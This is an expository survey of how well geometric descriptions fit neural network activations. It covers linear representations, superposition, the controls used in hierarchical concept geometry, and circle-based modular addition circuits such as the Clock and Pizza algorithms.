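# How Closely Geometric Descriptions of Neural Networks Match the Networks Themselves

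## What a geometric description claims and how its match is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by weights learned in training, then applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting list is the network's activation at that layer for that input. An activation of 768 numbers is a point in 768-dimensional space, so a few thousand inputs give a cloud of points. A geometric description is a claim about the shape of that cloud, such as that the activations lie on a line, a circle or a helix, or that each activation is a sum of a few fixed directions.

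Researchers use geometric descriptions to explain how a network produces its answers, to monitor it for particular concepts and to change its behaviour. Almost none of these descriptions are exact. Some have negligible errors, while others leave out a large part of what the network does, and a plot of the point cloud rarely shows how large the error is.

Many of these networks are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads that vector and adds its output to it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a direction one layer writes therefore stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

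Researchers often use two tools, principal component analysis (PCA) and linear probes. PCA finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. It needs no labels, and if the first two directions account for nearly all the variation, the points lie close to a flat sheet that one can plot. A linear probe, which does need labels, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and uses the total to predict a property of the input, such as whether the text is in French. A probe can detect a property that accounts for too little of the variation to stand out in PCA, but only if someone has labeled that property.

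### Directions, sums and the room for them

The most common geometric description is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularized, a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 447 new papers from 2025 alone that use the term, and found that its meaning varies between them. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong reading, which is that every feature a network uses is a direction. The weak reading is that some features are directions, and it is almost impossible to refute because any counterexample can be treated as a feature the claim doesn't cover.

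They fix this by making each claim about one feature and naming the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the data. The definition can change the result considerably. Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99% accuracy. Probes for "black piece" and "white piece" on the same network reached only 62 to 75%, which on their own would look like evidence against a linear representation.

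Researchers also disagree about what "linear" should mean. On a strict reading, representing two features together means adding their vectors, and doubling a feature's value doubles its vector. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes features, such as a city's coordinates or the sine and cosine of an angle, that seem to break this rule even though they can be read off along straight directions. Lee and colleagues' survey lists circles among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. But *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* argues that such shapes can arise when a network adds up ordinary linear features whose values are correlated in the data. Finding a circle therefore does not settle whether the hypothesis holds until someone specifies which formulation they mean.

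A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data with more than d features, and the networks represented many of the extra features along overlapping directions, which the researchers called superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. The benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at a time.

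Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number h. The first feature adds +1 to h and the second adds −1, and each occurs independently with probability p. A pair of ReLU units recovers both features from h, except when both occur and cancel to zero. At p = 5%, this decoder accounts for about 95% of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half, no matter how rare the features are. A linear probe on h can therefore score poorly even though the network has kept both features.

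Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this gap precise by splitting the hypothesis in two. Linear representation is the claim that the network builds the activation as the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m, where z_i is the value of feature i and a_i is its direction. Linear accessibility is the claim that these values can be read back, meaning that each feature has a probe vector b_i whose inner product with the activation (multiply entry by entry, then add) is within a tolerance ε of z_i. They then ask how many dimensions d a layer needs for m features if at most k are active at once and the probes must work for every such combination.

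With nonlinear decoding, d on the order of k log(m/k) is enough, a 2006 result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. The decoder picks the feature list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that would produce the observed activation. Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs d of at least the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k), and that d on the order of k² log m is enough.

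The square comes from limiting the interference between active features. A linear reading of feature i contains the feature's own value plus a contribution from each other active feature, proportional to the overlap between b_i and that feature's direction. In the worst case these contributions all have the same sign and add up, so each overlap has to stay below about ε/k. The largest overlap among m random directions shrinks like the square root of (log m)/d, so pushing it down to ε/k takes about k² log m / ε² dimensions. The lower bound is harder to prove because the proof has to rule out every arrangement that uses substantially fewer dimensions, including those in which the b's differ from the a's.

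With all the constants in these formulas set to one, a million features with ten active at a time need about 115 dimensions under nonlinear decoding and somewhere between 500 and 1,400 under linear decoding. With twenty active, the nonlinear figure roughly doubles, while the lower and upper linear figures roughly triple and quadruple. Each formula depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm, so even linear decoding leaves room for exponentially many features.

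The gap means that at some widths the activation determines every feature value, yet no set of linear probes recovers them all. It is less obvious whether the network itself could use features in that range. A neuron in the next layer does slightly more than a probe, since it computes a weighted sum, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function. Garg and colleagues show that for on/off features this extra step does not substantially reduce the width required, as long as the function is monotonic (never decreasing as its input grows). However, they require features to be recovered even in the worst case. The code that puts two features on one number fails this standard because it loses both whenever they occur together, but it still works well on average when that is rare. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that average accuracy on a particular distribution of features can behave quite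 differently from worst-case accuracy.

In the same framework, the direction in which a network writes a feature can differ from the direction a probe uses to read it. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the cat probe has to be perpendicular to the direction in which the network writes "happy", but the two writing directions need not be perpendicular to each other. Garg and colleagues construct an extreme example in which every feature's writing direction is nearly perpendicular to its own reading direction, while all the writing directions point almost the same way. This mismatch disappears if all the vectors have length close to one. Experimenters can't assume that about a trained network in advance, so if they add a probe's vector to an activation to insert a feature, they may be adding the wrong vector.

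### Approximation and idealisation

In *Approximation and Idealization*, the philosopher of science John Norton (2012) distinguishes two practices that scientists tend to conflate. An approximation is an inexact description of the system being studied. An idealisation is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties describe the first system inexactly. Norton's example is a body falling through a weakly resisting medium. Its speed at time t is (g/c)(1 − e^(−ct)), where c is the friction coefficient, and early in the fall this is very nearly gt. Scientists approximate when they describe this body's speed as "about gt", and idealise when they reason instead about an imagined second body that falls in a vacuum with a speed of exactly gt.

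One can always turn an idealisation into an approximation by discarding the second system and keeping only the inexact description, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, if a sphere of radius one is stretched along a single axis into a longer and longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36. The ellipsoids approach an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is 2. So 2.36 is an excellent approximation of the ratio for a long ellipsoid, but the cylinder is a poor substitute for the ellipsoid when estimating that ratio.

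Norton drew this distinction for statistical physics, but it also applies to networks. "These activations lie within 10% of a circle" is an approximation, and anyone with the activations can check it. A program that adds exact angles on an exact circle is a different system from the network. Theorems and experiments about the program hold for the network only in the respects in which somebody has compared the two. In another of Norton's examples, a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

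Norton sets no general limit on how inexact an approximation may be. A 10% error can be acceptable in one context and far too large in another. For geometric descriptions of activations, how much error is acceptable also depends on the context, and on what the error is a percentage of.

### Six ways to measure the match

Suppose the activations at some layer have three coordinates. The first two lie on a circle of radius one, with all angles equally likely. The third is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, independently of the angle. We are testing the description that the activations lie on the circle. The first two coordinates each have a variance of 1/2 and the third has a variance of 0.01, so the circle accounts for 1/1.01 of the total variance, or 99.0%.

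Suppose the rest of the network takes one of two forms. In the first, the output depends on which half of the circle the point is in, as given by the sign of the first coordinate. In the second, a later unit computes the sign of the third coordinate, which becomes the output. Projecting the activations onto the circle sets the third coordinate to zero. The first network's output does not change, but the second network's accuracy falls to chance because the later unit receives zero on every input.

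| Test | Output depends on position on the circle | Output depends on the third coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the circle | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Accuracy of a linear probe for the sign of the third coordinate | 100% | 100% |
| Effect of moving the point to the opposite side of the circle | Output flips | None |
| Accuracy after projecting activations onto the circle | 100% | 50% |

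Variance explained is one minus the ratio of the average squared distance between the activations and the description's predictions to the total variance. It weighs every coordinate by its size, which may have little to do with the coordinate's effect. For example, a later weight of 10 turns ±0.1 into ±1, as large as the circle itself. A high figure for the plane that PCA finds also doesn't show that the points lie on a circle, because points that filled a disc evenly and had the same variance would give the same 99.0%.

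Real networks show the same mismatch. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, who split a language model's internal vector for a concept into two parts. One part, built from 16 directions in a set that tracks how activations affect the likelihood of each word, held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping this part for its counterpart from a second concept brought the second concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped instead. The models were proprietary and Shi and colleagues know of no replication, so the exact rates should be treated with some caution.

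Probe accuracy is the share of inputs, preferably ones left out of the probe's training, on which the probe predicts the property correctly. It tests whether the information is present. In the table, the probe is equally accurate on both networks, although nothing downstream in one of them depends on the third coordinate. Lee and colleagues want every claim to specify whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used, because a probe alone can support only claims about formation. A low score is also ambiguous, as the earlier example of two features on one number showed.

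Evidence that a network uses the described shape comes from interventions, in which the experimenter changes an activation partway through a run and observes the output. Patching inserts a value from another run or from the fitted shape, and steering pushes the activation towards a chosen concept. These tests can show that the shape affects the output, but they can miss the effect of anything the experimenter holds fixed. If a third network's output depends on both the angle and the third coordinate, moving points around the circle without changing the third coordinate would still change the output just as the circle description predicts, and the test would not reveal that the third coordinate also matters.

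A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the description's prediction, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the loss rises. The loss is the error that training minimises; for a language model, it is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. In the example, this test shows that the third coordinate matters. But the loss is averaged over inputs, so it can hide a rare failure. If the sign of the third coordinate decided the output on only 2% of inputs, the substitution would remove the information needed for those decisions but lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point.

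Researchers often convert the rise in loss into a percentage called loss recovered, where 100% is the original network and 0% is the network with that activation removed. Some remove it by setting it to zero and others by setting it to its average, which changes the percentage. Suppose the loss is 3.0 originally, 3.1 after substitution, 10 with the activation set to zero, and 5 with it set to its average. The same description then recovers 98.6% of the loss if researchers use zero and 95% if they use the average.

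All the measures so far come from samples of inputs. A proved accuracy bound doesn't depend on which inputs are sampled. It is computed from the network's weights with the help of the description, and it guarantees that the network gets at least a certain share of a stated set of inputs right. The bound can be correct but weak, for example if it guarantees 60% accuracy for a network that is always right, and it doesn't cover inputs outside the stated set. It also matters which quantity the proof bounds. In the example, one can prove that every activation lies within 0.1 of the circle, but the description still omits the 0.1 that one unit needs.

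Each of these numbers should be compared with a control, which is the same measurement made on something the description should not fit. On average, a random plane captures two thirds of the variance of a cloud of points in three dimensions but about 0.3% in 768 dimensions, so capturing 99% is much more striking in 768 dimensions. For probes, the usual control is an untrained network of the same design. A control rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test, but it can completely change how a score should be interpreted. Karvonen and colleagues, whose results Shi and colleagues report, trained probes on networks that take records of chess moves as input. Probes for the right to castle scored 0.89 even on a network with random weights, because that right correlates with the move number and with how the record is written.

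## Word meanings as parallelograms and polytopes

Word embeddings assign each word one fixed vector, which a program learns from the words that appear near that word in text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". If the match were exact, the four vectors would be the corners of a parallelogram, and the step from "man" to "woman" would equal the step from "king" to "queen".

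In the usual test, the answer is the word whose vector is closest to king − man + woman, excluding the three query words. Linzen (2016) and Nissim and colleagues (2020) pointed out that without this exclusion, the closest word is often one of the query words, such as "king" itself.

A little geometry shows how lenient the rule is. Call the step from "man" to "woman" g and the step from "king" to "queen" h. The computed point is king + g, so its distance from "king" is the length of g and its distance from "queen" is the length of g − h. Without the rule, "queen" can win only if the difference between the two steps is shorter than g. For steps of equal length, this means the angle between them must be below 60 degrees. With the rule, the steps could be at right angles and "queen" would still count as correct, provided no other permitted word was closer. So a correct answer may show little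 more than that "queen" is a near neighbour of "king". (The standard test compares angles instead of distances, but it has the same weakness.)

### Parallelograms from word counts

Even so, the steps are more parallel than they would be by chance, and word statistics explain much of the reason. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes how the vectors of word2vec, a widely used embedding method, approximately follow from a table with one row and one column per word. Each entry is the logarithm of P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j)), the ratio of how often words i and j occur together to how often they would if they were independent.

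Suppose each word has a few attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and each attribute multiplies this ratio by its own factor. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the row for "king" differs from the row for "man" only by the contribution of royalty. The row for "queen" differs from the row for "woman" by the same amount, so the four rows form an exact parallelogram.

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, develop a theory of this kind and use it to explain four earlier observations. The parallelograms are clearer when the table holds logarithms instead of raw ratios. They appear even when an embedding keeps only the few directions that capture most of the table's structure, and they improve and then level off as it keeps more. They also remain when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired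 words, such as "king" with "queen", from the text. The attribute argument makes this last result less surprising, because each row also records how a word co-occurs with thousands of others.

Real words have meanings that a list of attributes doesn't capture. "King" is also a chess piece and a surname, so its row contains counts that "queen" doesn't match. *Analogies Explained* (2019) had already derived the linear relationship from the same kind of table, with explicit terms for the error. If an attribute varies continuously, as season does across the months, a similar argument predicts circles instead of parallelograms.

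Parallelograms also appear inside language models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues looked for them among the directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rebuild activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The parallelograms fit much better after the researchers removed directions that track irrelevant properties such as word length. The fit therefore depends on which differences the measurement includes.

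### Choosing an inner product

This dependence is a bigger problem for language models, because training leaves the angles between word vectors largely undetermined. A language model's final-layer activation at the last token is its context vector λ. The model also stores a fixed unembedding vector γ for each token in its vocabulary. The probability it assigns to each token is proportional to the exponential of the inner product of λ and that token's γ.

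Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that multiplying every token vector γ by an invertible matrix, and every context vector λ by the inverse of that matrix's transpose, doesn't change any probability. For example, two tokens with vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, and their inner products with a context vector (a, b) are a and a + b. If the token vectors become (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the context vector becomes (a, a + b), the inner products stay the same, but the tokens are now at right angles. Anyone who claims that two concepts are perpendicular therefore needs a reason to prefer one of these equivalent versions.

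They propose choosing the version in which concepts that can vary independently, which they call causally separable, are perpendicular. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, since a word can't be both French and Russian. An inner product that makes every causally separable pair perpendicular is a causal inner product.

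To estimate one, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of a concept does little to predict the value of a causally separable concept. This leads to whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding vector and then rescales the space so that the vocabulary has the same variance in every direction. The assumption still leaves one free number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to one.

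They tested the idea on LLaMA-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, using word pairs from an analogy dataset. For a given concept, the differences between the words in each pair were more parallel to a shared direction than the differences between words in random pairs. This is a better test than the original analogy task because it measures the differences directly, whereas the original task can accept a poor parallelogram if the right word happens to be the nearest one.

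Some of the perpendicularity may exist without whitening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 tend to be almost perpendicular even under the ordinary inner product, and offers a theoretical explanation based on how the model is trained.

### Categories as corners and hierarchies as right angles

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can define gender, but no such pairs define "is an animal". Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the framework to features without such pairs. Under their definition, adding the "animal" vector to the context vector must make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds of animal words such as "dog" and "cat".

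Every animal word must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector, because otherwise adding that vector would favour some animals over others. With a suitable origin, every other word has an inner product of zero, and the animal vector's length equals the shared value. Park and colleagues don't expect training to produce this exactly. They expect the inner products to scatter around the two values, with a spread small compared with the gap between them. The exact structure is an idealisation in Norton's sense, and the scatter measures how far the real model departs from it.

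A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors of its members. If the model can assign any set of probabilities to the members, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four.

The theory also predicts right angles between levels of a hierarchy. The vector for "bird" should be the vector for "animal" plus a refinement perpendicular to it. The step from "mammal" to "bird" should also be perpendicular to the animal vector, because making a text more about animals should not shift it toward birds over mammals.

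Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B, a model with 2,048-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. They took 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words, from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. For each category, they fitted a vector that separates its words from the rest of the vocabulary while keeping their inner products with it as equal as possible. They then subtracted each parent category's vector from its child's. The cosine between the result and the parent's vector was close to zero, as predicted, but not when they used the ordinary inner product.

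They also added a parent concept's direction to the context vector. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The theory predicts that this addition leaves the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words unchanged for every word pair. The average change was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across pairs was 1.22, so the odds of a typical pair shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other. The prediction therefore held much better on average than for individual pairs.

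This experiment is also weaker evidence than it appears. Adding a direction changes the log-odds between two words by the inner product of that direction with the difference between the words' vectors, whatever the context, because no later layer processes the altered activation. The experiment therefore measures the same geometry a second time, and it uses category vectors fitted to the word lists without holding out any words.

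### The same shapes in nonsense categories

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the published code on word lists where they did not expect this structure. One set contained emotion words grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and another contained five categories of unrelated words. In an earlier version of the work, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, one category of unrelated words began with "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine".

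The plots looked much like those for animals. Joy appeared perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions, and the nonsense categories formed neat simplices. Animal categories also formed simplices when the researchers replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones. The researchers concluded that the published results follow trivially from whitening and high dimension.

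Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. A handful of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions will almost never line up like this, so almost any short list of categories gives a simplex, the general form of a triangle or tetrahedron.

Random directions in high dimensions are also usually close to perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 1/64 in 4,096 dimensions and about 1/45 in Gemma-2B's 2,048. Whitening strengthens this effect by spreading the vocabulary evenly over all directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* notes that an inner product under which all distinct concepts are perpendicular would satisfy the definition of a causal inner product, whether or not the concepts are separable.

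However, randomness alone does not explain the result for hierarchies. The hierarchy test measures the angle between a parent's vector P and the difference C − P, where C is the child's vector. If C and P are unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine of that angle is −0.71, which is far from zero.

The zero can instead come from the word lists, because every word in the child's list is also in the parent's. Suppose all word vectors are perpendicular and have length one, and a category's vector is the average of its N words. Each word in the category then has an inner product of 1/N with the category vector, and so does the average of any subset of those words, including the full set. The child's average minus the parent's average therefore has an inner product of exactly zero with the parent's average, whatever the words mean. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language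 Models* makes this argument with six invented tokens. It uses sums, which give an inner product of −2 in its example, but the argument works with averages.

### Controls that separate the explanations

Park replied that the plot of joy and sadness was made without estimating a vector for joy. Using the critics' word lists, he found a cosine of 0.22 between the vectors for joy and sadness, about ten times the typical value for random directions in that space. The positive cosine fits the theory, in which joy and sadness, though opposites, share the component for emotion, just as birds and mammals share the one for animals.

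He agreed, though, that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the revised paper added several. One replaces the parent with a randomly chosen category, which moves the cosine far from zero. This shows that high dimension alone doesn't make the cosine zero. But unrelated random vectors would also give a value far from zero, so the baseline can't show that the model has learned a hierarchy.

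In a more informative test, Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the words. This breaks the link between vectors and meaning but keeps each child category's word list inside its parent's. The cosine stayed close to zero, so the original measurement could not distinguish a learned hierarchy from nested lists. They then fitted each category on a separate random 70% of its words, so that some of the child's words were missing from the parent's list.

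| Measurement on Gemma-2B | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Parent against child minus parent, all words used | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| The same, with a separate 70% of words for each category | Near 0 | About −0.2 |
| Held-out words projected onto their category's vector (theory: 1) | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Cosine between sibling categories | Higher than for distant categories | Near 0 |

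The idealised case with perpendicular word vectors explains the −0.2. If the parent has twice as many words as the child and each list loses 30%, the cosine is −0.24, because the child's words that are missing from the parent's list are perpendicular to the parent's vector. With the real vectors the cosine stays near zero, because an animal word left out of the fit still has roughly the same inner product with the animal vector as the words that were included. So the 70% test and the held-out test both check whether a category's vector generalises to new words, which random vectors can't do in any number of dimensions.

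The same approach could test the polytopes. With around 100 words in 2,048 dimensions, some direction separates almost any list of words from the rest, so a plot of the words used for fitting will look tidy even if the list is arbitrary. The theory makes the stronger prediction that a category's words cluster at its corner. Park wrote that in practice they are slightly dispersed, but a convincing test would measure the spread on held-out words and compare it with the spread for shuffled vectors. Networks trained to classify inputs do show this kind of clustering, which is called neural collapse. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how the final-layer representations of each category in these networks converge to a corner of a simplex.

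Another test is to predict the hierarchy from the geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) fits directions for attributes and infers that one concept falls under another when it scores highly on the other's attributes. When checked against WordNet, these inferences reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false inclusions, with a maximum of 100) of up to 77.1 for animals in a LLaMA model. In every domain, they scored higher than inferences from random directions or from directions based on simple averages. This is good evidence that the vectors carry information about the hierarchy, although a score of 77 still means many errors.

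### A hierarchy in the word counts

Structure that passes these controls must come from training. Nava and Wyart trace it to the same word co-occurrence counts that produce parallelograms. Their account is an alternative to Park and colleagues' theory, which suggests that the structure exists because the model manipulates categories separately. Nava and Wyart found that words closer together in WordNet's tree co-occur more often, and that this excess co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. In their fit, each step multiplies the excess by about 0.29.

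They used this to derive which directions should account for the most variation in the word vectors. The leading direction varies only with how general a word is. The next separates the two largest branches, such as plants and animals, because words within a branch share more of their co-occurrences than words across branches. Later directions split each branch into finer groups. They tested this on small trees of 15 words drawn from many parts of WordNet. The main directions matched the prediction far better than shuffled labels did, both in word2vec and in Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors, and the conclusions held with or without whitening.

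They then built vectors from the fitted curve alone, without a language model, and repeated the parent–child test. The cosines were again close to zero, though not exactly zero even in this noiseless model, while a baseline with shuffled parents gave values well away from zero. Park and colleagues treat the right angle as the ideal and departures from it as imperfect learning, whereas on Nava and Wyart's account small departures follow from the word statistics. Comparing the departures in a trained model, category by category, with those predicted from the word counts would help decide between the two accounts.

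Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but did not arise because it is useful. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that its usefulness isn't needed to explain it. Their theory covers word2vec directly, and nobody has yet extended it to the training of transformers. The method behind the polytopes works only at the final layer, where whitening has a justification, and only for concepts that single words can express. Golechha and colleagues note that it is unclear how to apply the method to a concept such as truthfulness.

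## Modular addition as rotation on circles

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In general, a + b modulo n is the remainder after dividing a + b by n. The task has so few inputs that researchers can test a small network on every one, which makes it well suited to checking a geometric description closely.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network reads three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and scores each of the 113 possible answers. Its residual stream has 128 dimensions. Four attention heads move information from the number tokens to the equals sign, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and memorised those first. Its accuracy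 on the remaining pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

### Adding angles

According to Nanda and colleagues, the network solves the task by representing numbers as angles. For a whole number k, called the frequency, and w = 2πk/113, the number a becomes the point (cos wa, sin wa) on a circle. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle once in order. With k = 14, each number is 14/113 of a turn beyond the previous one. In both cases, adding 113 to a number moves it through a whole number of full turns, back to the same point, so the wrapping happens automatically.

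To add two numbers, the network has to add their angles, and two school formulas give the result:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Each term is the product of a function of a and a function of b. A purely linear network can't compute such products, so the attention heads and the ReLU neurons have to compute them or something equivalent.

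Finally, the network compares the total angle with the angle of every possible answer c:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

For a given c, cos wc and sin wc are constants that the network can store as weights, so this last step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder.

For 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The angles add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. The score for 2 is cos 0 = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 each score cos 72° = 0.309, and 0 and 4 each score cos 144° = −0.809.

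Modulo 113, the neighbours are much closer. The runner-up scores cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, about 0.0015 less than the correct answer. Changing k changes which wrong answer comes second but not the size of the gap, because 113 is prime and the numbers still occupy the same 113 evenly spaced positions. The network converts scores to probabilities by taking exponentials, so to make the correct answer 100 times as likely as the runner-up, it would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000. That would take large weights, which the training procedure penalises.

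Adding the scores from several frequencies gives a much larger gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one. The trained network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer, 16 away from it, scores about 2.59. That wrong answer is two positions from the correct one on the circle for k = 14, where it scores 0.994, but it is on the far side of the circle for k = 52, where it scores −0.651. To reach the same odds of 100 to 1, the network has to multiply its scores by only about two.

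### How much of the network the formula explains

Nanda and colleagues fitted this sum of cosines, with one adjustable coefficient per frequency, to the network's scores for all pairs and all answers, about 1.44 million in total. The five coefficients account for 95% of the variance in the scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on pairs outside the training set from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the unexplained 5% was making the network's performance on those pairs slightly worse.

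They also checked the intermediate steps. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, make up almost all of the weights from the neurons to the scores, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the weights' total size. Along each of those directions, the predicted cos w(a+b) or sin w(a+b) explains 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. Deleting the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Keeping only those directions halved the network's original loss.

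Individual neurons match this description less closely. A polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those 433 with their polynomials raised the loss by 3% and changed no answers.

The percentage changes in loss overstate the differences because the loss itself is so small. A loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that the network typically gives the correct answer a probability above 99.9999%. When the researchers cut the connection that lets the residual stream bypass the neurons, the loss nearly quadrupled but accuracy didn't change. For this network, the formula is an excellent approximation of the scores, and the part it misses doesn't affect which answer gets the highest score.

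The part of the scores outside the five frequencies mattered much more earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed it during training, and the loss of this stripped version began to fall before the full network's loss did. So the rotation circuit was forming while the network still failed on new pairs. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the work to other kinds of group, describes the leftover memorisation as noise that hampers the general algorithm until training removes it.

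### Clocks and pizzas

The formula describes the circles at the start and the scores at the end, but several computations could connect them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and proposed two such computations. The Clock algorithm uses attention to multiply sines and cosines as above. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead.

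On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs (4, 4), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all add up to 8, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from the centre to 4. The pair (9, 11) also adds up to 8 modulo 12, and its midpoint lies towards 10, on the same line but on the other side of the centre. Doubling the direction of the midpoint gives the right answer either way, since 4 doubles to 8 and 10 doubles to 20, which is also 8. In general, the midpoint is

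cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

and a network that doubles its angle while keeping its length produces the score

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that shrinks as a and b move apart on the circle. The algorithm fails when a and b are exactly opposite. On the clock face, (1, 7) and (2, 8) both have their midpoint at the centre, but the first pair adds to 8 and the second to 10. With an odd modulus like 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and their scores are nearly the same for every possible answer.

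Zhong and colleagues found signs of the Pizza algorithm in a network whose attention was fixed to weight both numbers equally. When they reduced the numbers' embedding vectors to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99.2% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only that circle, the network got 32.8% of pairs right, and its errors occurred at particular differences between the two numbers, as the algorithm predicts. With three circles it got 91.4% right, because two numbers opposite each other on one circle usually aren't opposite on another. A standard network with trainable attention got every pair right with three circles.

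Fits of this kind can mislead, as the 75% shows. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly at one frequency, the Clock formula with the best choice of scale would still explain 8/π² of the variance, or about 81%. The wrong algorithm can therefore fit well, so one has to compare a high percentage with the percentage for the alternative.

### ReLU neurons as rectangles under a curve

Zhong and colleagues ran every input and showed that the neurons double the angle, but not how they do it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found the mechanism in Pizza-type networks in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024).

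Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has a preferred direction φ. It is active when the midpoint of the two inputs lies within 90 degrees of φ, and most active when the midpoint lies exactly at φ. In trained networks, its output weights favour answers whose angle is almost exactly 2φ.

Suppose there were infinitely many such neurons, with their preferred directions spread evenly round the circle. If s is the direction of the midpoint, their combined vote for an answer c would be the integral

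∫ ReLU[cos(s − φ)] · cos(wc − 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(2s − wc)

taken over a full turn. Because 2s is w(a+b), up to whole turns, this is the cosine score again. A real network has finitely many neurons, so it computes a sum instead, in the way that one estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, whose height is the value of the curve at φ and whose width depends on the neuron's weights. At one frequency that Yip and colleagues examined, neighbouring preferred directions were about 3 degrees apart on average.

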